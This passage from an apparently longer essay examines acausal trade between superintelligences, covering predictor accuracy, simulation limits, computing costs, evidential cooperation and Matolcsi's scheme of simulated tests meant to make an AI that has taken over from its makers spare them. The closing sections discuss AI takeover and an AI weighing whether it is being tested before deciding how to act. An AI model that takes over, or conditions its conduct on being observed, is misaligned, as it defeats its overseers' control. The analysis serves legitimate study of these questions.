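The threshold depends on the stakes. In the dilemma with a psychological twin, where defecting adds only $1,000 to a possible million, the same calculation gives 50.05%. Newcomb's problem has the same threshold, as expected if Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem with the other prisoner in the predictor's place. Lewis thought the problem didn't require the extremely reliable predictor of the usual story.

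The agent may also doubt that her partner is predicting her at all. Say that it is a predictor of the kind described with probability q and otherwise simply defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3pq, and defecting has one of q(4 − 3p) + (1 − q). Cooperating is better when

q > 1 / (6p − 3).

With a perfect predictor, q has to exceed 1/3. With p = 0.9 it has to exceed about 0.42, and with p = 0.7 about 0.83. At p = 2/3, even certainty isn't quite enough. So if the predictor is modestly less accurate, the agent has to be much more confident about what sort of partner she has.

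However, a predictor can be accurate without giving anyone a reason to cooperate with it. One that forecast defection for everybody would have been right about fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends, or 70%, which is above two-thirds, but its forecast would have been the same whatever they did. For an agent to have a reason to cooperate, her partner must be more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects, and with these payoffs the difference in probability must be more than 1/3. The same test applies to a partner who makes no prediction and merely reasons as the agent does.

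### Heinen's dilemma

Heinen reads Alexander as requiring perfect simulation, and argues that simulation fails whether it is perfect or not. His argument against perfect simulation has three premises.

1. A perfect simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
2. Communication between real universes is impossible. It follows that an AI can't communicate with its own perfect simulation.
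3. Acausal trade requires the AI to observe its simulations. It follows that perfect simulations can't support acausal trade.

The mistake is in combining the first two premises. Alexander's universes can't communicate because nothing in one can affect another. But a simulation runs on a machine inside its owner's universe, so the owner can read that machine's memory even if the simulation matches another universe in every internal detail.

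Heinen adds that whatever happened in the simulation would influence the AI and push it off its original path. That's true, but this influence is harmless if the simulated agent's choice doesn't depend on what the AI does. On an ordinary computer, the AI can copy the memory without disturbing the simulated history. It becomes a problem when the simulated agent is trying to predict the AI, because the agent then has to predict how the AI will react to what it sees in the simulation.

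Heinen objects to imperfect simulations both because their drift would be undetectable and because the AIs may differ in complexity. A simpler AI would lag behind when it simulated a more complex one, so the members of a pact would have to agree on a limit to their complexity. But they could agree on a limit only through acausal trade, which on his account already requires one.

This half of the dilemma is stronger, though not as strong as Heinen thinks. Universes with no causal connection have no shared time, so a simulation that takes a million years to simulate one day can still give the right answer. The delay matters only if the AI has to act before the simulation finishes. An AI might still be too weak to simulate a stronger one at any speed, which would limit exact simulation to weaker partners, although it might sometimes be able to prove what a stronger one will choose. A trade also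 doesn't require a perfect simulation. With the payoffs above, a simulation that has drifted enough to get one choice in five wrong would still be accurate enough, if the partner is certain to use it.

Heinen's last objection is that Alexander can't assume consciousness is mathematical, because nobody understands it. But a predictor only needs to get the agent's behaviour right, and a simulation without consciousness might do that. The objection would affect prediction only if consciousness made agents behave in ways that no computation could reproduce.

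### Chaos and quantum chance

Whether a simulation drifts depends on the universe. Every cell in the Game of Life is either on or off, so a correct simulation has no rounding errors and never drifts. In a universe with continuous quantities, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow exponentially, which physicists call chaos. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in 10^30 becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 100 days, and each further day of forecasting requires one more binary digit of information about the starting conditions.

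Chaos rules out most shortcuts to simulating a universe, but it doesn't prevent exact simulation by a predictor that works from first principles. Such a predictor takes the starting conditions from the program that defines the universe, to every digit the program generates, whereas weather forecasters have to measure theirs.

Probabilities are much less sensitive to small changes. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that has measured every molecule in the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics permits, and gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories. A coarse model of how agents behave could still work despite chaos for the same reason.

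Quantum mechanics creates a different problem that remains even with perfect knowledge of the starting state. Simulating an agent's wave function gives a weight to each possible choice, such as 0.9 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting, but it doesn't determine which choice the agent makes in a given branch.

Bell's theorem makes it very hard to maintain that some hidden fact settles the outcome of a quantum measurement in advance. In a game that Aaronson uses to explain the theorem, a referee gives each of two separated players a random bit, and each answers with a bit of their own. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and the same answer otherwise. Any plan agreed beforehand wins at most 75% of the time. Players who share a pair of entangled particles can win about 85%, and experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions behind such results. If the particles carried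 fixed answers to every measurement, those answers would work like a plan agreed beforehand, and the players could still win at most 75% of the time. So the outcomes can't have been settled in advance, unless the particles signal faster than light or the referee's bits are somehow correlated with the hidden answers.

For trade, it may be enough to predict the weight of the branches in which an agent makes each choice. A partner that cooperates in branches with 90% of the weight is well worth trading with, and if Everett is right that every branch is real, the weights fully describe what the agent does. No predictor could reliably guess the choice of an agent that decides by a fair quantum coin, but few agents have a reason to decide that way when they could gain from being predictable. A superintelligence on reliable digital hardware would probably make the same choice in almost every branch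 where it had the same code and inputs. Quantum chance would have a much larger effect on which superintelligence got built in the first place.

### Choices that may have no probabilities

Aaronson considers a more radical possibility, that some human choices are so unpredictable that no outsider could give reliable probabilities for them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. For example, people have no agreed way to assign a probability to meeting aliens within 500 years, whereas they can easily agree on the chance that the last digit of a stock index will be even three weeks from now.

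Aaronson's argument starts from the no-cloning theorem, under which no physical procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Some quantum states may have survived from the Big Bang, never having passed through a larger object that an observer could have measured without disturbing it. Aaronson calls these "freebits". If they exist, even a being that had measured everything measurable could not assign them probabilities. Chaos in the brain might amplify them. A single photon could shift a few molecules near an ion channel, making one neuron fire, then others, and eventually changing a decision.

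Aaronson acknowledges that each step could fail. The best-known candidate for carrying freebits is the radiation left over from the early universe, but hot matter emitted it about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and that matter might count as a measurable intermediary. Someone shielded from the radiation deep in a mine would presumably lose this kind of freedom until they came back up. Aaronson claims only that the picture is coherent and that science could refute it, for instance by showing that brains are as predictable as digital computers with random-number generators attached.

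Even if Aaronson is right about brains, his argument mainly concerns a predictor that must scan an existing person without destroying them. He sets aside limits on computing power because they can't stop one agent from predicting another that has somewhat less. The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown states, and he notes that anyone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. A predictor that defines a universe by its program and starting state has that information, so it can calculate the weights of the choices in that universe.

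But it can't tell which starting states the real distant agents have, or how much weight each deserves. The universal prior would supply weights, but Aaronson doubts that it is the true prior. A reasoner who uses it can learn the right probabilities from data almost as fast as possible, but that doesn't mean the reasoner knows them beforehand. Since no data ever arrive from distant universes, this is a more serious problem for the predictor than no-cloning is.

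The argument largely doesn't apply to digital minds. Aaronson imagines an AI that breaks ties between options by watching a gerbil scurry around a box. The gerbil might make the AI unpredictable, but if someone disconnects the box, anyone with a copy of the program can work out what the AI will say. Alexander's traders are superintelligences, and one that wanted partners could keep itself predictable by leaving out inputs like the gerbil.

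Aaronson also argues that a coarse model couldn't reliably predict every player in Newcomb's problem, because a player could decide by whether the name of some obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. He thinks the predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of the person. This argument is convincing for a predictor that must never fail, but weaker for one that has to be right more than two-thirds of the time about agents who are mostly thinking about the payoffs. The experiments Aaronson cites don't settle whether coarse models can reach that level for humans. Researchers used brain scans to predict, with about 60% accuracy and at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons people would press. Aaronson's typing program did a little better, but neither task is much like deciding whether to keep a bargain.

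### Cooperation based on similarity

The most developed alternative to simulation is evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduces the idea with a twenty-player game. Each player can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives herself $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Oesterheld argues that if the players think alike, a player who cooperates should expect more of the others to cooperate too.

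Cooperating costs a player $5, so it pays if her cooperation is evidence of more than 2.5 extra cooperators among the other nineteen. Her choice must therefore raise the probability that each of them cooperates by about 13 percentage points. With a thousand other players, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Oesterheld applies the argument to the multiverse because it may contain so many agents that weak correlations add up. He thinks that people on Earth are rarely similar enough for the argument to work, and that they usually have better evidence about each other anyway.

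Agents cooperate by promoting other agents' values when doing so takes little away from their own. Oesterheld imagines somebody who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where hardly any is left. She can add 1 unit to her own goal or 100 units to the goals of distant agents who care about art, science or happiness. Somewhere an art lover may have the opposite opportunity, in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first has reason to expect that if she helps the art lover, the art lover will also help her.

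Suppose that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with her, but a billion others do, and that her cooperation raises each of their chances of cooperating by one percentage point. She can then expect ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue, which almost certainly contains some blue ones. The comparison assumes, as he acknowledges, that the chances are mostly independent. If the 1% is instead the chance that correlated choice works at all for reasoners like her, there is a 99% chance that she gains no cooperators.

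Oesterheld argues that a way of making decisions is compatible with all sorts of goals, so agents can think alike about cooperation and want different things. If so, the agents who reason enough like her aren't limited to near-copies, who share her values and therefore have nothing to trade. The claim is plausible for explicit principles, since two people can both accept EDT and disagree about what is good. It's harder to know whether it holds for everything else that affects a real decision.

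A few agents might be inclined to do the opposite of what she does, but they can't cancel out a strong positive correlation in a large group. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Oesterheld expresses this using covariance, a measure of how much two choices vary together. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. This limit applies only to the average, so it doesn't show that any particular agent's correlations are positive.

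Her reasons for cooperating also affect what she can infer. If she cooperates because of superrationality, her choice is no evidence about agents who find the idea ridiculous. A player called Dennis also can't adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" and expect the others to follow it, because if they reason as he does, each will make an exception for herself.

A harder problem is that nobody has a good way to measure similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models were told that the other player's decision-making was 60% similar to their own. In one response, the model cooperated because it assumed a 60% chance that the other player would reach the same conclusion and a 40% chance that it would defect regardless. In another, the model defected because it reasoned that similar players would both see defection as the dominant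 strategy. The 60% figure is also ambiguous. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is better if there is a 60% chance that the other player is a perfect match and a 40% chance that it is certain to defect, because the chance of a perfect match only has to exceed 1/3. But if 60% is the chance that the two choices match, defecting is better, because that chance would have to exceed 2/3 to favour cooperating.

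Hofstadter's argument also applies only to symmetric games. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) defines these as games where all players have the same options and swapping the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. In such a game, everyone can at least see what "the same choice" would be. A civilisation with one star and a superintelligence with a galaxy can't rely on this, and they must somehow arrive at matching ideas of a fair deal.

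### What a formal model adds

Treutlein treats the situation as a bargaining problem, although the agents don't actually bargain. He assumes a finite number of agents who maximise expected utility, follow evidential decision theory (EDT), and can commit once to a compromise. He also assumes that different agents' contributions add up, which excludes anyone who cares about average happiness across the multiverse.

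He shows that the agents can reach an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose Alice can give up 1 unit of her utility to create 2 for Bob, while Bob can give up 1 unit of his to create 1 for her. If both do so, Alice ends up where she started and Bob gains 1. Opportunities like this remain as long as the two trade off their utilities at different rates.

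The agents still have to agree on the weights without talking. Treutlein suggests they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. Its mathematical justification might make it stand out to agents who think separately. But using it requires knowing what would happen without a deal, which is unclear when nobody negotiates. The solution can also be unstable, because some group of agents may do better by leaving to form a smaller pact.

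Treutlein also uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about how everyone's actions are correlated, under which each agent's action has the best expected result given that she takes it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium without making anyone worse off can be one too. So cooperation is consistent with agents who reason from evidence, but so are many other outcomes. The theorem doesn't show that real agents will hold the beliefs that any of these outcomes requires.

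He deliberately leaves open what makes one agent's decision depend on another's and how anyone could tell. He also sees a circularity in the reasoning. An agent needs to know how others will respond to each of her choices before she can choose, but they are trying to work out the same thing about her, so she can't form her beliefs first and decide afterwards. For this reason he finds no principled line between evidential cooperation and trade by mutual simulation, though he thinks humans might manage the first and probably only superhuman AIs could manage the second.

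Combining the methods can also backfire. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players in his donation game. When a player brings in a postcard marked C, for cooperate, the postal worker tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect, and lets her change her choice. Her choice now gives her almost no evidence about what the others will do, so she switches to D. The other players have all heard similar predictions and done the same, which leaves them all worse off than if they had heard none.

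A superintelligence that simulated its partners before deciding could no longer treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. Oesterheld's solution is updateless reasoning, in which the agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew the simulation's result. Without such reasoning, a partner that had already been simulated would cooperate only if its choice depended on a prediction of what the superintelligence would do.

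## How much computing it takes to run another universe

Alexander assumes that his superintelligences have enough computing power to model other universes. He may be wrong, because some universes might behave in ways that no computer can calculate, however long it runs, and others might take more steps to calculate than any predictor could ever perform.

### What no computer can work out

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can also calculate what any physical process will do. Nobody has proved that our universe satisfies the physical version, and other universes might not. If a universe satisfies it, a predictor that knows its laws and starting state can calculate its state after any given number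 of steps.

Even then, some problems have no general solution. The most famous is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Suppose that a program H could do this correctly for every program. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will loop forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist. A predictor that is simulating an agent might therefore wait for a decision without ever learning whether one will come. It can avoid this by asking only what the agent has done by some deadline, since it then has to run the simulation only that far.

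Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's output for each input, and only some programs have it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it. Cooperating when given a particular input is one such property. A predictor can still work out the answer for particular programs, and an agent who wants partners could choose to run a program that is easy to analyse.

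*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes much further, arguing that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, and that no computer could therefore simulate our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this would follow only if getting from one state of the universe to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does. The reply is convincing, because no general method can tell whether a given pattern will ever appear in the Game of Life, yet a laptop can work out the next step by counting each cell's neighbours.

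### One universe inside another

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has used these ideas to define what it means for one universe to simulate another. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, divides a universe into a computer and its environment, with time passing in discrete steps. (A version appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025 as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*.) If the environment starts in state w and the computer in state n, the laws of the universe amount to a function g:

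g(t, w, n) = the state of the environment and the computer after t steps.

One universe simulates another if, for every starting state of the second universe and every number of steps, the first can be set up so that its computer eventually produces a complete description of the second universe as it is after that many steps, and then stops.

A computer in one universe can simulate another universe if two conditions hold. The first is that the physical Church–Turing thesis holds in the simulated universe, so some program calculates its function g. The second is that the simulating universe can contain a computer that runs any program, which Wolpert calls the reverse physical Church–Turing thesis. That computer can then simulate the other universe by running the program for g. If two universes each meet both conditions, each can simulate the other.

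A universe can even simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. This seems impossible at first, because the program would have to describe a computer that contains the program, which describes the computer, and so on. Wolpert gets around the regress with Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable rule Q that takes an input x and the code of a program, the theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that

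e(x) = Q(x, e) for every x.

The theorem lets a program use its own complete code as data. Wolpert defines Q(x, e) as the state of the universe after t steps if the environment starts in state x and the computer starts with program e. By the theorem, there is a program that computes the state of everything at step t from the environment's starting state, including the state of the computer it is running on.

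However, the answer always arrives after step t. If the computer finished by step t, its memory at that step would have to hold a description of both the environment and that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. A self-simulating computer can therefore reconstruct its universe's past but can't predict its future. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer only counts until step t, then starts working out what the environment was like at that step.

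Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can determine which universes can simulate a given universe, or which can simulate themselves. So a predictor has no method that would correctly tell, for every possible partner, whether that partner could simulate it, although it might recognise many who could.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert's work also challenges the popular belief that each simulation inside another must be computationally weaker than the one above. The challenge holds for his idealised universes, where a computer can always add more memory. But a computer with fixed memory has to share it with everything it simulates, so in practice the levels may well get weaker.

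Wolpert doesn't work out how long a simulation must take compared with the period it covers, how this depends on the size of the environment, or how hard it is to find the self-simulating program. He suggests studying which universes can simulate each other within a time limit, and what happens if the simulation only has to be approximately right. He doesn't assume that our own universe meets the conditions of his theorems.

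### The cost of simulating physics

Physics limits how fast any computer can run. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, because it needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable quantum state to another. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter in the observable universe and calculates that it could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. The same matter could store about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

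These numbers are also lower bounds on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. A predictor that turned everything it could see into a computer could therefore, at best, replay one universe like its own, in about the time the original history took. Simulating a region with a millionth of the energy over the same period would take about a millionth of the operations. A non-quantum computer would do far worse. Writing out the general state of 300 quantum bits takes about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than Lloyd's 10^90 bits could hold.

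Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, instead calculates the energy a simulation would need. The area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can contain, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. Vazza finds that the observable universe could contain 3.5 × 10^124 bits. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, encoding them would take 8.9 × 10^108 erg, but the universe contains only 2.7 × 10^78 erg. Encoding the Earth in full detail would take about 3 × 10^59 erg, roughly the energy from converting all the stars in a globular cluster into energy, and every step of the simulation would take about as much again.

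He also considers a coarser Earth that leaves out everything smaller than 1.2 × 10^(−21) centimetres, a scale he chose because physicists have detected neutrinos that probe it as they pass through the planet. Encoding the starting state takes only 4.3 × 10^35 erg, or about two minutes of the Sun's output. But the simulation must advance in steps of 4.1 × 10^(−32) seconds, and even a black hole used as a computer would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds equal 1.3 million years.) He concludes that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate this coarser Earth.

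The delay might not matter to a predictor without a deadline, but the energy required would. At Vazza's minimum rate, each simulated second of the coarse Earth takes about 10^67 erg, so all the energy in the observable universe would be enough to simulate roughly 8,000 years. The energy needed depends heavily on the length of the time steps. Vazza also tries steps of 10^(−20) seconds, close to the shortest interval that anyone has measured in a laboratory, and still finds the power impractical for a simulation that keeps up with real time. But with these steps, a slow, cold computer would need about 4 × 10^55 erg per simulated second, and the universe has enough energy to simulate the Earth's entire history hundreds of thousands of times.

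The energy figures also include the energy needed to erase every bit at every step. Lloyd points out that flipping a bit requires energy but need not dissipate it, so a reversible computer could in principle reuse most of its energy. Vazza acknowledges reversible computing but says that some erasure is unavoidable, for instance when correcting errors. Since this doesn't mean that a computer must erase every bit at every step, his totals are better read as the energy required by one way of computing than as a strict minimum.

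### The cost of simulating minds

Bostrom's estimates are far lower because he counts only minds. He estimates that the human brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second and that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate that history in one second using about a millionth of its power. Lloyd's 10^120 operations would be enough to simulate at least 10^84 such histories. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe would take more than 10^80 operations per second, while simulating one human mind would take 10^15 to 10^20.

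Simulating minds takes much less computing than simulating a whole physical universe because very little of the physical world affects what people notice. All the senses together supply only about 10^8 bits per second, so simulating convincing input takes little computing compared with running the brain. Bostrom's simulators can leave out the interior of the Earth and store distant stars in compressed form. If somebody notices a mistake, the simulators can edit her memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

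Vazza's critics therefore say that he refuted the wrong hypothesis. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that critiques which assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Edge and Brown (2026) made the same objection in a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which had published Vazza's paper. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* compares Bostrom's simulation to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. Vazza had argued that once many people started doing experiments, keeping their experiences consistent would soon take as much computing as simulating the planet. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) responded on social media that he stood by his position.

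The critics are right about what Bostrom's argument requires, but a predictor can't take the same shortcuts if it wants to know what actually happens. If a simulator invents what somebody sees through a microscope, the image may be convincing but differ from what the real microscope would have shown. If the real image would have led to a discovery, the simulated history is wrong. Editing memories is worse, because it changes the agent whose choice the predictor is trying to learn.

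Bostrom's figure also takes human brains as given. A predictor working from first principles has to find out which brains exist. That depends on billions of years of evolution, in which the movement of a few molecules can determine whether a mutation occurs. A predictor that models only minds can learn how a certain kind of mind tends to choose, but not which individuals are born or what happens to them. That is enough for the weak version of the claim if the predictor has some other way of knowing which kinds of mind are common.

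The savings may also shrink when the distant agent is a superintelligence. If it has turned much of its universe into a computer and uses the whole computer to reach a decision, following its reasoning step by step takes as many operations as the original reasoning. A predictor would need a shortcut, such as a proof that the rest of the reasoning can't change the answer.

### Running every program at once

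So far, we have assumed that the predictor knows which universe to run. If it doesn't, it could use the short program that runs every computable universe, a few steps of each at a time. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber points out that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the interruptions, because nothing happens in their universe while its program is paused.

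*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a method called FAST for dividing computing time among programs. In phase i, the computer runs every program p whose length ℓ(p) is at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) instructions. A 300-bit program runs for one instruction in phase 300, two in phase 301 and four in phase 302, restarting from the beginning each time. The total work roughly doubles with each phase too, so the program's share stays at about 2^(−300), which is also its weight in the universal prior.

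A universe with a 300-bit description therefore runs about 2 × 10^90 times slower than it would alone. Suppose that the predictor can spend Lloyd's 10^120 operations, and that each one advances some program by one step. A single universe then gets the following number of steps:

| Length of the universe's program | Slowdown | Steps out of 10^120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^89 |
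| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10^60 | 6 × 10^59 |
| 300 bits | 2.0 × 10^90 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 400 bits | 2.6 × 10^120 | less than one |

Nobody knows how long the shortest program for our universe is. If it has 300 bits, the predictor can run it for 5 × 10^29 steps, which is 1/2,000 of Bostrom's lower estimate for simulating human mental history. That estimate leaves out all the physics that produced the humans. If the program has 400 bits, the predictor would probably run out of resources before it could simulate the universe's first step.

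In theory the method is nearly optimal, because it computes each universe as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a constant factor. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors, but this one is 2^ℓ(p). Levin search runs all programs in parallel with the same shares of time to find one that solves a given problem, and *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, says that such constants make this search impractical. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an alternative that also searches for proofs about which programs are fast. This removes the large multiplying factor but adds an even larger fixed amount of computing time.

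Levin search also requires a way to check whether each program's output is a solution, as one can check a proposed factor of a large number by dividing. A predictor of distant universes has no similar way to check whether a program describes a universe that really exists.

The slowdown comes from not knowing which program to run. A predictor with good reasons to pick out one 300-bit program could run it alone and compute only that universe's steps.

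### Predictors with more computing power

A bigger computer lets the predictor run only slightly longer programs for the same number of steps, because the slowdown doubles with every extra bit of program length. Lloyd estimates that the universe could have performed roughly (t/t_P)^2 operations, where t is its age and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds. By this formula, a universe ten times as old could have performed a hundred times as many operations, which would allow programs only six or seven bits longer.

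Universes with different constants might have more computing power. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) notes that a higher speed of light would increase computing power and stronger gravity would reduce it. In Lloyd's formula, doubling only the speed of light multiplies the number of operations by 32, enough for five more bits.

Vazza explored much larger changes. He generated a million imaginary universes, letting six constants each vary over 40 orders of magnitude, and looked for ones that could run his coarse Earth in real time on the equivalent of a nuclear reactor's power. Some could, but only with constants many orders of magnitude away from ours, and he assumed that intelligent life could arise there. He thinks nothing useful can be said about universes with entirely different laws. In Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren't living in a computer simulation*,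 the researchers Vopson and Moreno similarly point out that proofs based on our physics only calculate the resources needed under our own rules.

The amount of computing might not matter in some universes. An infinite Game of Life grid could contain a computer that never runs out of memory or time, so a slowdown of 2 × 10^90 would only delay its results. A superintelligence on the grid could in principle run every computable universe for as many steps as it liked, including ours if ours is computable. But a superintelligence in our universe couldn't simulate a mind that large. Alexander's pact requires each party to predict the other, so the weaker party would have to rely on a proof about the stronger one or a coarse model of it.

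A universe might also allow hypercomputation, meaning calculations that no Turing machine can perform. A machine that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs could tell whether an agent running on an ordinary computer would ever reach a decision. It could also approximate the universal prior as closely as desired. But it couldn't predict every machine of its own kind, because the argument with H and D also applies to programs that can consult such a machine. Wolpert's results don't cover such universes, and nobody has shown how to build a hypercomputer in ours.

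## Finding the agents that exist among all those that could

A predictor with unlimited computing power could simulate any universe, but it would still need to know which of the simulated agents actually exist, or how much weight to give each one. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed a trade that raises this problem, between civilisations that keep control of the AIs they build and AIs that have taken control from their makers. Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, objected in the comments that such traders could not find each other.

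### A bargain with AIs that may be simulated

Matolcsi imagines that a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and then colonises a large part of its universe. The civilisation spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build AI. In some of these simulations, a young AI with goals of its own takes over. It is clever enough to defeat its makers but not yet to detect the simulation.

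The simulators watch what the AI does next. To earn a reward, it must spare its makers and rewrite its own code so that it will leave them free on their planet for at least a billion years. It must do this before it can find out whether its world is a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

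These simulated tests are meant to protect the makers of AIs that are not in simulations. A real AI can work out that somebody may be running such tests, but it can't tell whether it is in one. Suppose that it wants as many paperclips as possible and gives probability s to being in a simulation. If it spares its makers, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't, so it should spare them when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9%). Once it has rewritten its code to spare them, it can conquer the rest of its universe, and its makers will stay safe even if it eventually becomes sure that it is real.

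Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade under another description. The successful civilisations give up planets in their own branches, and in return AIs they will never meet spare somebody else. (He calls the figure of ten made up, and expects the simulators to choose a better one.)

A commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objected that victorious AIs could run simulations too. Suppose the makers keep control in one case out of 1,000 and then run a million simulations. If each victorious AI ran 100,000 simulations that offered no reward, only about 1% of simulated young AIs would be in simulations that offered one, well below the 9% threshold. But an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips across all branches has no reason to count simulations. It can compare the ten million planets that the successful civilisation gives as a reward with the 999 that the victorious AIs give up, and the unrewarded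 simulations change neither number. Matolcsi agreed that running many simulations matters only for AIs that don't reason in this way.

### Payments that miss their target

The examples so far have assumed that every AI wants paperclips. Real ones might want many different things, and another commenter thought the scheme would then require too many resources. If it takes 100 bits to specify which superintelligence a planet like Earth produces, there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possibilities, and no civilisation could give ten planets to each.

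Matolcsi replied that no civilisation has to. Each could spin a "quantum wheel" and simulate whichever AI came up. An AI that arises in a 2^(−100) share of the failed branches would then be rewarded in a 2^(−100) share of the successful ones. Variety on its own is therefore not a problem, provided the wheel picks each AI as often as it arises in the failed branches.

Soares argued that it would not. His objection has four steps.

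1. The AIs worth trading with are those that arise in branches with substantial quantum weight.
2. The simulators can't observe other branches, so they choose whom to simulate with a model. The model will include a great many AIs that look plausible but arise almost nowhere.
3. If the model spreads its probability over 2^N times as many AIs as nature does, it has N bits of excess entropy.
4. Only about 2^(−N) of the simulators' budget then goes to AIs that exist. With 10 excess bits, that is a thousandth of the budget, and with 20 it is a millionth.

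Nature and the model may both spread their probabilities unevenly. If P(x) is the true share of AIs of kind x and Q(x) is the share that the model gives them, the number of excess bits is

N = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x)), where the sum runs over every kind of AI that exists.

Soares illustrated the difficulty with a gas. Suppose somebody compresses a mole of gas, about 6 × 10^23 molecules, into a corner that takes up an eighth of a chamber, and then lets it expand. Long afterwards, anyone could easily invent an arrangement of molecules with the right temperature and pressure. But if the motion ran backwards, the real molecules would gather in the corner again, while almost no invented arrangement would. Because the chamber is 2^3 times the size of the corner, a model based on temperature and pressure alone has about three excess bits of uncertainty per molecule, or about 1.8 × 10^24 bits for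 the whole mole.

Guessing how the gas was arranged ten minutes ago and simulating forward from there hardly helps, since that guess has nearly the same excess. The simulators would have to start when the gas was still in the corner. Soares suggested that, by analogy, anyone who wants to know which civilisations exist may have to start from the Big Bang, which would take the enormous amount of computation that Lloyd calculated.

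The gas example also suggests a limit to the objection. An invented arrangement of the molecules still has the right pressure, even though the positions are wrong. If what matters for a trade, such as what AIs tend to want and whether they keep bargains, is more like pressure than positions, then the excess entropy that matters could be small. Soares allowed for this when he said that the relevant part of the model is the part that covers which civilisations fail. Nobody in the exchange estimated N, so the argument shows how quickly payments shrink as the model gets worse, but not how bad the model would be.

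### Too few survivors to pay

Soares made another objection that is easy to confuse with this one because both involve a power of two. It concerns how many civilisations survive to offer compensation, however well they target it. Suppose that a civilisation lost control of its AI and would have kept it only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone a particular way. The branches where it succeeded have a weight of 2^(−75), or about 1 in 4 × 10^22. To compensate the AIs for one star in each failed branch, a surviving civilisation would have to give up about 4 × 10^22 stars. Soares chose 75 because that is roughly where a survivor would have to give up its whole universe in return for one star in each failed branch.

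He was not claiming that anyone should think success this unlikely. Someone might give a civilisation a 50% chance of success because she doesn't know how hard the problem is, even though nearly all the branches from its present situation end the same way.

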